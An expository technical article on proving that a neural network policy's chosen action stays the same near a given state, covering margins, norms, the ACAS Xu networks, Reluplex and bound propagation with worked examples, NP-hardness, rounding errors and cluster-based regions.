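# Pointwise robustness of neural network policies: proving that a decision does not change near a known state

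## What it means for a decision to be unchanged near a state

A decision rule is pointwise robust at a given input if every input close enough to it leads to the same decision. The idea comes from image recognition, where the decision is a label such as "stop sign". It also applies to software that controls something, where the decision is what to do next.

At each step, a controller receives a *state*, a list of numbers that describes the situation (distances to obstacles, speed, heading), or an observation of the state such as a camera image, and picks an *action*. The function from states to actions is the *policy*, written π. If the policy is a neural network and the list of actions is short, the network usually computes one score per action, and the policy takes the action with the best score. This kind of policy is a classifier, like a network that labels pictures, but its inputs are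 states and its classes are actions. Some learned controllers instead perform regression, which means they output a quantity. *Safety verification for deep neural networks* (Kwiatkowska, 2018) lists traffic-sign recognition as classification but PilotNet, a car-driving network from the chip maker NVIDIA, as regression. For a quantity, "unchanged" has to mean "changed by only a little", which is a different property.

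PilotNet learned by imitating recorded human drivers, and many policies that choose among a few actions also learn by imitation. A log records the states an expert (a person, a planning program, or a stronger network) encounters and the action it takes in each, and training fits a new network to the log. The states in the log are called *expert states*. There are finitely many of them, and the log has no data for the states in between. Checking pointwise robustness at an expert state shows whether the policy's decision changes near a state for which the log has an action worth copying.

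### The definition, the margin and the maximum safe radius

Take a state s₀, a way of measuring distance ‖·‖ and a radius ε > 0. The policy is pointwise robust at s₀ with radius ε if

π(s) = π(s₀) for every state s with ‖s − s₀‖ ≤ ε.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) wrote the condition in this form for image classifiers in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. The *ball* around s₀ is the set of states within distance ε of s₀, and a *counterexample* is a state in the ball where the policy chooses a different action than at s₀. In image recognition, a counterexample is usually called an "adversarial example", even when no adversary is involved.

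The same condition has a numerical form. Let a be the action chosen at s₀ and let f_b(s) be the score of action b in state s. The *margin* is

m(s) = f_a(s) − (the highest score of any other action at s),

and the policy is pointwise robust if m(s) stays positive throughout the ball. (A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and then the outcome depends on how the policy breaks ties.) One detail is easy to get wrong: a has to be the same action for the whole ball. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, print a formula in which the winning label may depend on the input. Some label always has the highest score, so every network satisfies that formula. Their explanation underneath gives the intended version, with one label for the entire region.

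The *maximum safe radius* at s₀ is the supremum of the radii at which the policy is pointwise robust there, or equivalently the distance from s₀ to the nearest counterexample. The distance to any known counterexample is therefore an upper bound on it, and any radius at which robustness has been proved is a lower bound.

In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) trained a linear classifier with one input x on five examples, with 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. The classifier outputs class 1 when 0.932x − 0.647 ≥ 0, which puts the boundary at about 0.695. It classifies all five examples correctly, but the maximum safe radius is about 0.3 at x = 1 and about 0.005 at x = 0.7, a difference that accuracy does not measure.

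For a straight-line score like this one, the radius is the margin divided by the slope. A neural network's slope can vary, so a large margin at s₀ does not by itself prove that the decision stays the same nearby, because the margin could shrink quickly close to s₀. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a bound on how fast each score can change. If the score f_b of each action b can change by at most K_b per unit of distance, then action a has the highest score everywhere in the ball of radius ε as long as f_a(s₀) exceeds f_b(s₀) + (K_a + K_b)ε for every other action b.

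### What the word "near" leaves open

A robustness radius of 0.1 means little without a specified norm. In the L∞ norm, distance is the largest absolute change in any one feature, so the ball of radius ε around a state is a box, and all features can change by up to ε at once. In the L₂ norm, distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and in the L₁ norm it is the sum of the absolute changes. For an image of 784 pixels, a corner of the L∞ ball of radius ε is 28ε from the center in L₂ distance.

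The meaning of a radius also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Bastani and colleagues used ε = 20 for pixels that run from 0 to 255; on a scale from 0 to 1, the same ball has radius 0.078. Unlike pixels, the features of a robot's state generally have different units. If position is in metres and heading in radians, an L∞ radius of 0.1 allows changes of up to 10 centimetres and 5.7 degrees. If position is in kilometres instead, the same radius allows 100 metres, although the policy behaves the same way. Somebody therefore has to decide how many metres count for as much as one degree, either by rescaling the features or by giving each its own tolerance. No theorem determines this choice, and Kwiatkowska listed the norm, the size of the region and the notion of an acceptable perturbation as open questions.

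The ball can represent sensor error, where the robot is at s₀ but its instruments report some nearby s. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the ball as sensor noise or error in estimating the state. The right action is still the one for s₀, so an engineer wants the decision to stay the same, and the sensor's error bound is a natural choice for ε.

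Under the other reading, the robot has actually been displaced to s, ten centimetres to the side, where the best action may differ. An unchanged decision is then desirable only as far out as the expert would have done the same thing, and beyond that distance robustness is a defect. For example, a policy that turns left everywhere has an infinite maximum safe radius at every state. The formula and the proof are identical under both readings, so it is easy to prove something under one and claim it under the other.

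### From misread pictures to the "safety" of one decision

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found, for every network and every sample they studied, a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. Until then, it was natural to assume that a good network would keep giving the correct class within a small enough radius of a training image. To find the misclassified images, they looked for the smallest change r to an image x for which the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label while x + r remains a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser.

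In their results, a small network for handwritten digits had a test error of 1.64%. Optimised changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors. The counterexamples lie in small regions that random sampling almost never hits, so a policy that handles noisy inputs correctly in testing may still have a counterexample very close by. This explains much of the later interest in proofs. Researchers continue to study the phenomenon, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

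Robustness measured with an optimiser can depend on which optimiser is used. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on counterexamples found by L-BFGS. The new network was more robust when measured with L-BFGS, but not when measured with their own search method. They therefore defined robustness as a distance that does not depend on any attack. They also defined statistics for how often this distance falls below ε across a population of inputs, and how small it is on average when it does.

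In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) aimed to rule out counterexamples rather than just find them. Their method takes an image, a region around it and a family of permitted changes (scratches, camera angle, lighting), and searches the region exhaustively. They called the absence of counterexamples the safety of an individual classification decision, which they noted was also known as pointwise robustness or local adversarial robustness.

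The term "safety" overstates this property, which rests on the user's assumption that every point in the region truly belongs to the same class. The formal definition only compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that gives the image and every point around it the same wrong label counts as safe at that image. In a later talk, Kwiatkowska is more careful and presents safety at a point as one part of a larger safety-assurance process.

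Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, sought the maximum safe radius itself rather than a yes-or-no answer. They treated the search as a game in which one player selects a feature of the image (a group of pixels) and a second player alters pixels within it, trying to reach a counterexample at the smallest distance. If the first player cooperates, the optimal result is the maximum safe radius. If the first player works against the second, the result measures how far away counterexamples can be kept by restricting changes to certain features. Solving the full game is infeasible for a realistic network, so their program computes an upper and a lower bound and tightens both. The guarantee relies on a limit to how fast the scores can change, which makes it enough to check a finite grid of inputs instead of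 the whole ball. In one of their counterexamples, a small alteration changed the network's classification of a road sign from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight", which is close to changing a control decision.

### Four claims about one robot

Marzari and colleagues use a navigation task that is handy for separating claims people tend to run together. A policy receives laser distance readings and information about the goal, and scores three actions: forward, left and right. In state s₀ an obstacle is directly ahead. Suppose that the expert turned left there, and let B be a ball around s₀. Somebody might want to prove any of the following:

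- **Unchanged action:** π(s) = π(s₀) for every s in B.
- **Expert's action:** π(s) is what the expert would do at s, for every s in B.
- **No forbidden action:** π(s) is never "forward" for any s in B.
- **No collision:** no run of the robot and its environment together, from any start in B, ever reaches a collision.

Pointwise robustness requires the policy to keep choosing the same action, which is stricter than requiring it to avoid a forbidden one. Suppose the scores at s₀ are 2.0 for left, 1.9 for right and 0.1 for forward. Two centimetres away, left has dropped to 1.9 and right has risen to 2.0, while forward is still far lower. The action has changed, so the maximum safe radius is at most two centimetres. But the robot still turns away from the obstacle, and if there is free space on both sides, the change does no harm. The ban on "forward" may well hold in a ball many times larger.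 Marzari and colleagues write that ban as a condition on scores: the higher of left and right must exceed forward. For image classifiers, this is called *targeted* robustness, meaning protection against one particular wrong label. If a verifier reports a failure of pointwise robustness in this situation, the counterexample is real, but the robot did not need the property it violates.

Conversely, a robust policy can violate the ban by choosing "forward" at s₀ and at every nearby state, which drives it toward the obstacle. Robustness implies that the policy obeys the ban near s₀ only if the action at s₀ is allowed, which one evaluation of the network can check. With only two actions, one of them forbidden, the two properties are equivalent if that check succeeds.

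Agreement with the expert is harder to prove, because the log contains the expert's action at s₀ but perhaps at no other state in B. Unless the expert is a program that can be run on new states, people usually assume that the expert would take the same action throughout B. Huang and Kwiatkowska's group needed the same assumption for images. Under this assumption, the policy matches the expert throughout B exactly when its action matches the expert's at s₀ and does not change within B.

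Whether the robot avoids a collision depends on how it moves, so inspecting the network alone cannot establish that it will. Suppose that "left" and "right" only steer a robot that keeps rolling. If the readings flicker and the policy alternates between left and right, every decision respects the ban on "forward", but the robot rolls more or less straight into the obstacle. A swap that is harmless once may therefore be dangerous when repeated, which is a reasonable argument for requiring an unchanged action even where both turns are equally good. That requirement does not guarantee safety, because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, a policy can be robust at every time step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. The ban can also be stricter than necessary, since a slow robot might go forward for one step and turn in time.

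### Why the same demand fails at every state

*Global robustness* extends robustness from one state to all of them. In its plainest form, it requires that any two states within distance ε of each other get the same action. Almost no useful policy can satisfy this, however small ε is.

A policy that uses more than one action cannot be globally robust if its state space is connected, meaning that it is not split into separate pieces. Suppose the policy chooses "left" at one state and "right" at another, and a continuous path joins the two. We can mark points along the path so that neighbouring points are less than ε apart. Global robustness requires each point to have the same action as the next, so the first and last points must also have the same action, which is a contradiction. The same chain of small steps exists in any connected state space. A policy can therefore be globally robust only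 if it uses a single action or if the state space has gaps wider than ε, as when all features are whole numbers and ε is below 1. Izza and Marques-Silva prove the impossibility for classifiers with real-valued features.

Robustness is limited even at single states. Leino and colleagues show that if a policy takes different actions at two states and is robust with radius ε at both, the states must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the balls around them would share a point where the policy would have to take both actions. In the toy example above, 0.4 and 0.7 belong to different classes and are 0.3 apart, so no classifier that gets both right can be robust with radius 0.15 at both.

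A proof that a decision is unchanged within a stated radius of one named state covers only the states within that radius, so Izza and Marques-Silva's impossibility result does not rule it out. Their conclusion that attempts to certify robustness are futile goes too far. They target a definition that calls a classifier certifiably robust if, for any input, one can obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set" around it. They read "some set" as a fixed radius for all inputs, and under that reading the impossibility applies. If the set may shrink as the input nears a decision boundary, and the classifier's scores are continuous, only the points on the boundary lack a guarantee.

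A useful classifier can satisfy weaker global properties. Leino and colleagues add an extra output that means "no reliable answer" and require only that two nearby inputs never receive different real answers. On handwritten digits, with an L₂ radius of 1.58, their network was both correct and provably robust on 63% of inputs. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) describes how to convert any classifier by keeping its answers in a region where they are provably stable and flagging everything else. A moving robot cannot decline to act, so the flag must trigger a fallback, such as braking, and someone must show that braking is safe in all the flagged states.

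Another option is to exempt inputs on which the classifier is not confident. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) formulates the problem as finding the smallest confidence level above which no permitted perturbation changes the class. Its targeted version considers only changes to one particular class. For the robot, this would mean that no permitted perturbation changes a sufficiently confident "left" to "forward".

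## Collision-avoidance advisories checked at single states

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, part of the US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS X family. It outputs *advisories*, which are instructions to turn or to carry on. Researchers have used neural network versions of it to test verifiers since 2017. It suits this purpose because its state is a short list of numbers, it has only five actions, and the expert is a table that engineers can consult.

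The state has seven components: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of both aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

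To build the table, engineers modelled an encounter as a decision problem with uncertain sensor readings, then solved it in advance for a policy that makes collisions unlikely without raising too many needless alerts. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes how a single neural network replaced the table, and how 45 networks then replaced that one to make lookups faster. The 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory (five options) and τ (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds), and takes the other five components as inputs. It has six hidden layers with 300 hidden units in total, and it outputs one score per advisory. The policy chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so the margin is the lowest score among the other advisories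 minus the score of the chosen one.

The table has finitely many entries, but a network also outputs an advisory for every state in between. This can be an advantage, and Katz and colleagues report that the network sometimes does better than the table. But it also means that testing cannot cover every state. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, and a network could still output a bad advisory at a state that occurred in none of them.

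A ball around an input to one network varies only five of the seven state components. If an error in τ is large enough to select a different network, a proof about the first network does not apply.

### One state as a list of constraints

Every hidden unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, z, and outputs h = max(0, z). This function is the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU. A unit is *active* if z is positive, which gives h = z, and *inactive* otherwise, which gives h = 0.

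Suppose the network outputs advisory a at state s₀, and we want to know whether it does so throughout the L∞ ball of radius ε. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a follow-up to the Reluplex paper, write down the opposite of what they hope to prove:

- Each input lies within ε of its value at s₀.
- Each z equals its weighted sum.
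- Each h equals ReLU(z).
- Some other advisory scores at least as well as a.

A set of values that meets all four conditions includes a state in the ball where the advisory changes or ties, so it is a counterexample. If no such values exist, the conditions are *unsatisfiable*, and the network is pointwise robust at s₀ with radius ε. There are four other advisories, so the last condition splits into four problems, which can be solved on different machines. The encoding also works for the L₁ norm, but not for the L₂ norm, whose formula contains squares.

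Everything on the list is linear except the ReLUs. Linear constraints are easy to solve even in large numbers, and a ReLU becomes linear once we know whether it is active. We could therefore solve a separate linear problem for every combination of active and inactive units, but with 300 units there would be 2³⁰⁰ problems, or about 10⁹⁰.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden units and two actions, with

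h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and margin m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5.

At the state (1, 1) we get h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and m = 1.5. In the L∞ ball of radius r, each input ranges from 1 − r to 1 + r. How large can r be before the margin reaches zero somewhere?

*Bound propagation* uses the input ranges to compute bounds on the network's values, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 2 − 2r, so h₁ is also at least 2 − 2r (for r up to 1). The difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 2r, so h₂ is also at most 2r. The margin is therefore at least (2 − 2r) − 2r − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4r, which is positive for every r below 0.375.

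This proves robustness up to 0.375, but the bound is pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂. That would require x₁ to be at the bottom and the top of its range at the same time. Interval bounds allow this combination because they don't capture that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same x₁.

A better version keeps a linear formula for each bound instead of a number. For z between −2r and 2r, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + r, the line joining the endpoints of its graph. Hence h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + r, and substituting gives m ≥ x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − r − 0.5. Both inputs now appear once, with positive coefficients, so the worst case is the corner where both equal 1 − r. The bound there is 1.5 − 3r, which is positive, and so proves robustness, for every radius below 0.5.

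To get further, we split on h₂. If it is inactive, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 1.5 − 2r. If it is active, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, the x₁ terms cancel, and m = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is again at least 1.5 − 2r. The two cases cover the whole ball, so the decision is unchanged for every radius below 0.75. At 0.75 the corner (0.25, 0.25) is a tie, and slightly further out, at (0.24, 0.24), the margin is −0.02. The maximum safe radius is exactly 0.75. (The split only helps because we kept the linear formulas. With plain intervals, the active case still gives 1.5 − 4r.)

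In *branch and bound*, a verifier computes a quick bound, splits the problem where the bound is too weak, and repeats the process on each part. It can split the input region instead of a unit. For r = 0.7, interval bounds succeed when the region is divided into a uniform grid of 225 boxes, compared with two cases when we split on h₂. Splitting inputs is reasonable for a policy with five inputs, but not for one whose input is thousands of pixels.

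The state (1, 1) is also awkward because x₁ − x₂ is exactly zero there, which puts h₂ on the border between active and inactive. Bastani and colleagues' method for finding counterexamples stays in a region where no unit switches, and Katz and colleagues point out that it is unclear how such a method should handle a state on the border.

### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for each variable. When a value is outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts other variables so that the equations still hold. Reluplex gives each hidden unit two variables, z and h, and does not at first require h to equal ReLU(z). It repairs range violations first, then repairs units where h differs from ReLU(z) by changing one or the other. It splits a unit into an active and an inactive case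 only if that unit needs repair repeatedly (five times in the paper's implementation).

A possible run on the small network uses r = 0.5, a radius at which the linear bound just fails to prove robustness. The counterexample condition is m ≤ 0.

1. The range of x₁ + x₂ is from 1 to 3, so h₁ is certainly active and needs no split. The range of x₁ − x₂ is from −1 to 1, so h₂ is undecided.
2. The search tries x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 with h₂ = 0.5. Then m = 0, and all the linear constraints hold, but h₂ ought to be 0.
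3. Lowering h₂ to 0 raises the margin to 0.5, which breaks the condition m ≤ 0. Raising x₁ to 1 instead, so that h₂ = 0.5 is correct, raises h₁ to 1.5, and the margin is 0.5 again.
4. After more failures of this kind, Reluplex splits. In the inactive case, m ≤ 0 requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5, but the sum is at least 1. In the active case it requires x₂ ≤ 0.25, but x₂ is at least 0.5.

Both cases are impossible, so the constraints are unsatisfiable and the decision is the same throughout the ball. With r = 0.8, the search would find a counterexample, such as (0.2, 0.2), where m = −0.1.

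On a real network, much of the saving comes from the kind of reasoning in step 1. Reluplex keeps tightening the range of each variable during the search, and whenever a variable's range excludes zero, its unit needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often had to split only about 10% of the units. Reluplex also identifies which split led to a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once, without exploring their other cases.

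Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems involving two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest.

### Five states, five radii

Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one of the 45 networks at five arbitrary states, using five L∞ radii for each state. Times are in seconds.

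| State | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proved, 57 | proved, 609 | counterexample, 24 | counterexample, 239 | counterexample, 135 |
| 2 | proved, 5 | proved, 57 | proved, 285 | proved, 1,167 | proved, 5,880 |
| 3 | proved, 1 | proved, 53 | proved, 99 | proved, 436 | proved, 863 |
| 4 | proved, 7 | proved, 656 | counterexample, 1,168 | counterexample, 977 | counterexample, 2 |
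| 5 | proved, 6 | proved, 221 | proved, 1,331 | proved, 4,344 | proved, 14,560 |

Reluplex decided all 25 cases in a little over nine hours of computing, proving robustness in 19 and finding counterexamples in 6. The maximum safe radius is between 0.025 and 0.05 at states 1 and 4, and a few more runs at intermediate radii would narrow that range to any desired precision. At the other three states, the maximum safe radius is at least 0.1.

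Proofs take much longer as the ball grows. At state 5, the proof for a radius ten times larger took about 2,400 times as long, because more units can switch within the larger ball. The time needed to find a counterexample shows no such pattern. At state 4, the search took 2 seconds at radius 0.1 and almost 20 minutes at 0.05. Some of the searches were unnecessary, since a counterexample at 0.05 is also one at 0.075 and 0.1.

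Katz and colleagues measure distance in feet and angles in radians, but they don't give a scale for these radii. Taken literally, a radius of 0.1 would mean about an inch of distance and nearly 6 degrees of angle, so the radii probably refer to rescaled inputs. If the scaling gives each input a full range of length 1, a radius of 0.025 lets the distance change by about 1,500 feet and the angles by 9 degrees, all at once. It may be sensible for an advisory to change within such a box. States 1 and 4 could be near a place where the right advisory changes, and Katz and colleagues expect acceptable radii to differ from state to state.

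The experiment also doesn't compare the network with its expert, the table. The states were arbitrary, and a proof shows only that the network's advisory stays the same around each one, whether or not it matches the table's.

Katz and colleagues also checked ten properties over much larger regions, most of them requirements on which advisory may or must appear. For an intruder directly ahead and approaching, they proved for 42 networks that "clear of conflict" never has the best score, a requirement similar to the ban on "forward" for the navigation robot. Another property required one network to output only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left". Reluplex found a state where the network output neither and contradicted the table, and the team planned to retrain it. A failure can also reflect a poor requirement. One property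 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat the previous advisory. Choosing the regions is a separate problem, and *DeepSafe* (2017) approaches it by clustering the ACAS Xu data.

In their follow-up, Katz and colleagues propose requiring every score to change by less than ε within distance δ of the state, rather than requiring the advisory to stay the same. This makes sense even at a state close to a decision boundary, where the advisory has to change nearby. They tested five states with δ = 0.018. Four met the requirement with ε = 0.02, and the fifth met it only with ε = 0.03, after more than ten hours on one machine or two and a half on five. The requirement doesn't by itself guarantee that the advisory stays the same, but it does if the chosen advisory's score is at least 2ε from its closest rival's, since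 each score can move by less than ε.

### Why some networks will always be hard

The underlying problem is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. Katz and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

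Checking is easy here, because one can run the network on the proposed input. To show that finding is hard, Katz and colleagues translate a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not r" becomes 1 − r, and a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

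y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if none is. The formula has a solution exactly if the outputs for all n clauses can add up to n. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore be a fast solver for all such formulas.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values like 0.5. For this, Katz and colleagues' published construction adds ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) and permits outputs from 0 to ε, but this excludes no value between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, the output is 0, which is permitted. A simple fix is to require ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) to be at least 0.5, which, for x between 0 and 1, holds only at 0 and 1.

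The problem remains hard even for one ball around one state. Inputs between 0 and 1 form an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the state where every input is 0.5. For a 3-SAT formula with n clauses and k variables, a network can give action a the constant score n + k/2 and action b the sum of all the clause outputs and repair expressions. Action a scores higher at the centre, and b can tie with it somewhere in the ball if and only if the formula has a solution. If ties count as failures, checking pointwise robustness is therefore as hard as solving 3-SAT.

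The theorem means we should expect any verifier that always gives the right answer to run out of time on some networks. This is a worst-case result, so the network on a given aircraft need not be hard to check, and the ACAS Xu experiments needed far fewer splits than 2³⁰⁰.

### What current verifiers manage

The times in the table are from 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Eleven teams entered, up from eight in the previous round, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

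ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks. It now has 186 questions about the 45 networks and allows six hours for the whole set, an average of just under two minutes per question. In 2017, Reluplex's average time was longer than that on each of its ten properties. On the slowest property that it could prove for most networks, it averaged 2.7 hours per proof. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference.

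α,β-CROWN took first place overall. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, as in the small example, and runs on graphics processors. More than one straight line can bound an undecided unit from below, and the program adjusts the choice of line by gradient ascent to tighten the result (the "α" part). After a split, it includes the split's condition when computing the bounds (the "β" part). For small networks, it can also pass the problem to an exact optimiser. Many tools run a quick search for counterexamples before attempting a proof, since a single counterexample rules out a proof.

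Marzari and colleagues list Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, as sound and complete. Marabou did not enter the 2026 contest, so the ranking doesn't show how it compares. Marzari and colleagues compared running times on ACAS Xu and on policies for small control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, tools based on bound propagation outperformed exact solvers as the number of questions grew, and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled well. Marzari and colleagues still recommend Reluplex-style solvers for debugging, where the aim is to find a concrete bad state.

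Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The contest includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but some of the questions about it involve changes to only a single pixel.

The contest also gives some evidence about whether the verifiers are correct. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. This matters more as verifiers become larger and people write less of their code by hand. The second-place tool, vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

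### Proofs about exact numbers, code that rounds

The proofs so far treat the network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, so the deployed policy is a slightly different function.

Two machines can also compute different scores from the same weights if they sum the same terms in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the nearest representable numbers are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

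In the small network, a radius of 0.7499999999 is provably safe in exact arithmetic, because the margin at the worst corner is positive, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. But a 32-bit program rounds both inputs at that corner to 0.25 and computes a margin of exactly zero, which is a tie.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this gap to find misclassified inputs for networks that a verifier had declared robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argued in 2025 that even careful verifiers have this problem, because a bound that holds for the exact output may not hold for the output of the deployed code, which depends on the precision and order of its operations.

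Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex uses 64-bit arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It periodically measures the accumulated error and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. They suggest replaying the result in exact arithmetic, or having the verifier output a proof that a separate program can check. Another contest entry, PyRAT, aims to keep its bounds valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. These measures protect against errors in the verifier, but they do not address the difference between the exact network and the deployed one.

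Ladner and colleagues encountered that difference when checking counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted small violations of the constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results elsewhere.

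An engineer can do something similar for a deployed policy by fixing the precision and the order of operations, then proving that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error, not just zero. If that error were 0.0001 in the small network, the provable radius would drop from 0.75 to 0.74995. The hard part is establishing the error bound for the code and hardware that run on the aircraft.

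## Regions built from labelled training states

Katz and colleagues tried five radii, from 0.01 to 0.1, around each ACAS Xu state, but nothing about aircraft favours those values over others. In *TIGARS*, a set of notes on assuring the safety of self-driving road vehicles, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) make a similar criticism of robustness checks in general. They call the neighbourhoods in use "arbitrary and conservative" and point out that nobody can list in advance all the inputs around which a classifier should be constant. They do not see how pointwise robustness could support any claim about an autonomous vehicle's safety.

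Much of Bloomfield and colleagues' argument is about camera images. Two altered images can be equally far from the original in the usual norms even though one looks identical to it and the other looks plainly different, so no single radius separates the changes that should matter from those that shouldn't. This objection is weaker for a policy with a few physical inputs, where a sensor's error bound can supply the radius. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves treat ACAS Xu as a separate case and consider Reluplex promising for systems that engineers have already specified fully.

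A sensor's error bound doesn't determine how far from a known state the expert's action remains the right one. One option is to have the verifier compute the radius. *Verification of the learned model*, practical guidance for engineers by Grese and Pasareanu, describes searching for the smallest change that alters the decision, either across all inputs or for one input at a time, with separate limits for increases and decreases. Searching one input at a time avoids having to weigh a change in feet against a change in degrees. But a policy that tolerates a change in distance alone and a change in angle alone may still fail when both change together. Someone also has to decide whether the radius found is large enough.

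Another approach is to derive the regions from the labelled states. If many neighbouring states have the same expert action, that action is probably also right for the space between them. *DeepSafe* presents an algorithm based on this idea.

### Clusters with one label

*DeepSafe* starts with *k-means*, a standard method for dividing points into k clusters. K-means places k centres at random, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until no point changes cluster. It normally ignores labels. *DeepSafe* first sets k to the number of labels in the data. If a cluster contains several labels, it runs k-means again inside that cluster, with k equal to the number of labels there. It stops when every cluster has a single label.

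Each cluster then becomes a ball around its centre, with a radius equal to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre. A ball large enough to hold every point would extend into sparsely populated areas near the edge, where the label is less certain.

On the five examples from Izza and Marques-Silva's toy classifier, k-means with k = 2 separates 0, 0.3 and 0.4 (class 0) from 0.7 and 1 (class 1), so no further splitting is necessary. The class 1 cluster is centred at 0.85, and its examples are on average 0.15 from the centre, so its region runs from 0.7 to 1. The whole region is safe because the classifier's boundary is at about 0.695. A ball of the same radius around the example at 0.7 would cross the boundary and fail. Building the region from two examples moves it away from the boundary without needing to know where the boundary is.

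The class 0 cluster has its centre at 0.233 and an average distance of 0.156. Its region runs from 0.078 to 0.389, which excludes two of the cluster's three examples. Using the average distance as the radius always leaves at least one point outside the region, unless all the points are equally far from the centre. A proof for a region therefore may not cover every expert state in the cluster.

*DeepSafe* checks the densest clusters first, on the assumption that labels are most reliable where known states are close together. It defines density as n/r, the number of points divided by the average radius, so the ranking can favour large clusters over tightly packed ones. In five dimensions, for example, a cluster with ten times as many points as another and twice the radius gets five times the density score, but its volume is 32 times as large, so it has less than a third as many points per unit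 of volume.

### One query per wrong label

For a cluster with label a, the verifier checks each other label b by searching the region for a state where b scores at least as well as a. If there is no such state, the network never outputs b in the region, a property called targeted robustness. If the verifier rules out every other label, the network outputs a throughout the region, which is full robustness. Targeted robustness can be useful even when full robustness fails. *DeepSafe* gives the example of a network that reads traffic lights, where mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable but mistaking green for red is not.

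When the queries run one after another, the team starts with the label ranked second at the cluster's centre, because it is the most likely to overtake *a* nearby and Reluplex usually finds counterexamples faster than proofs.

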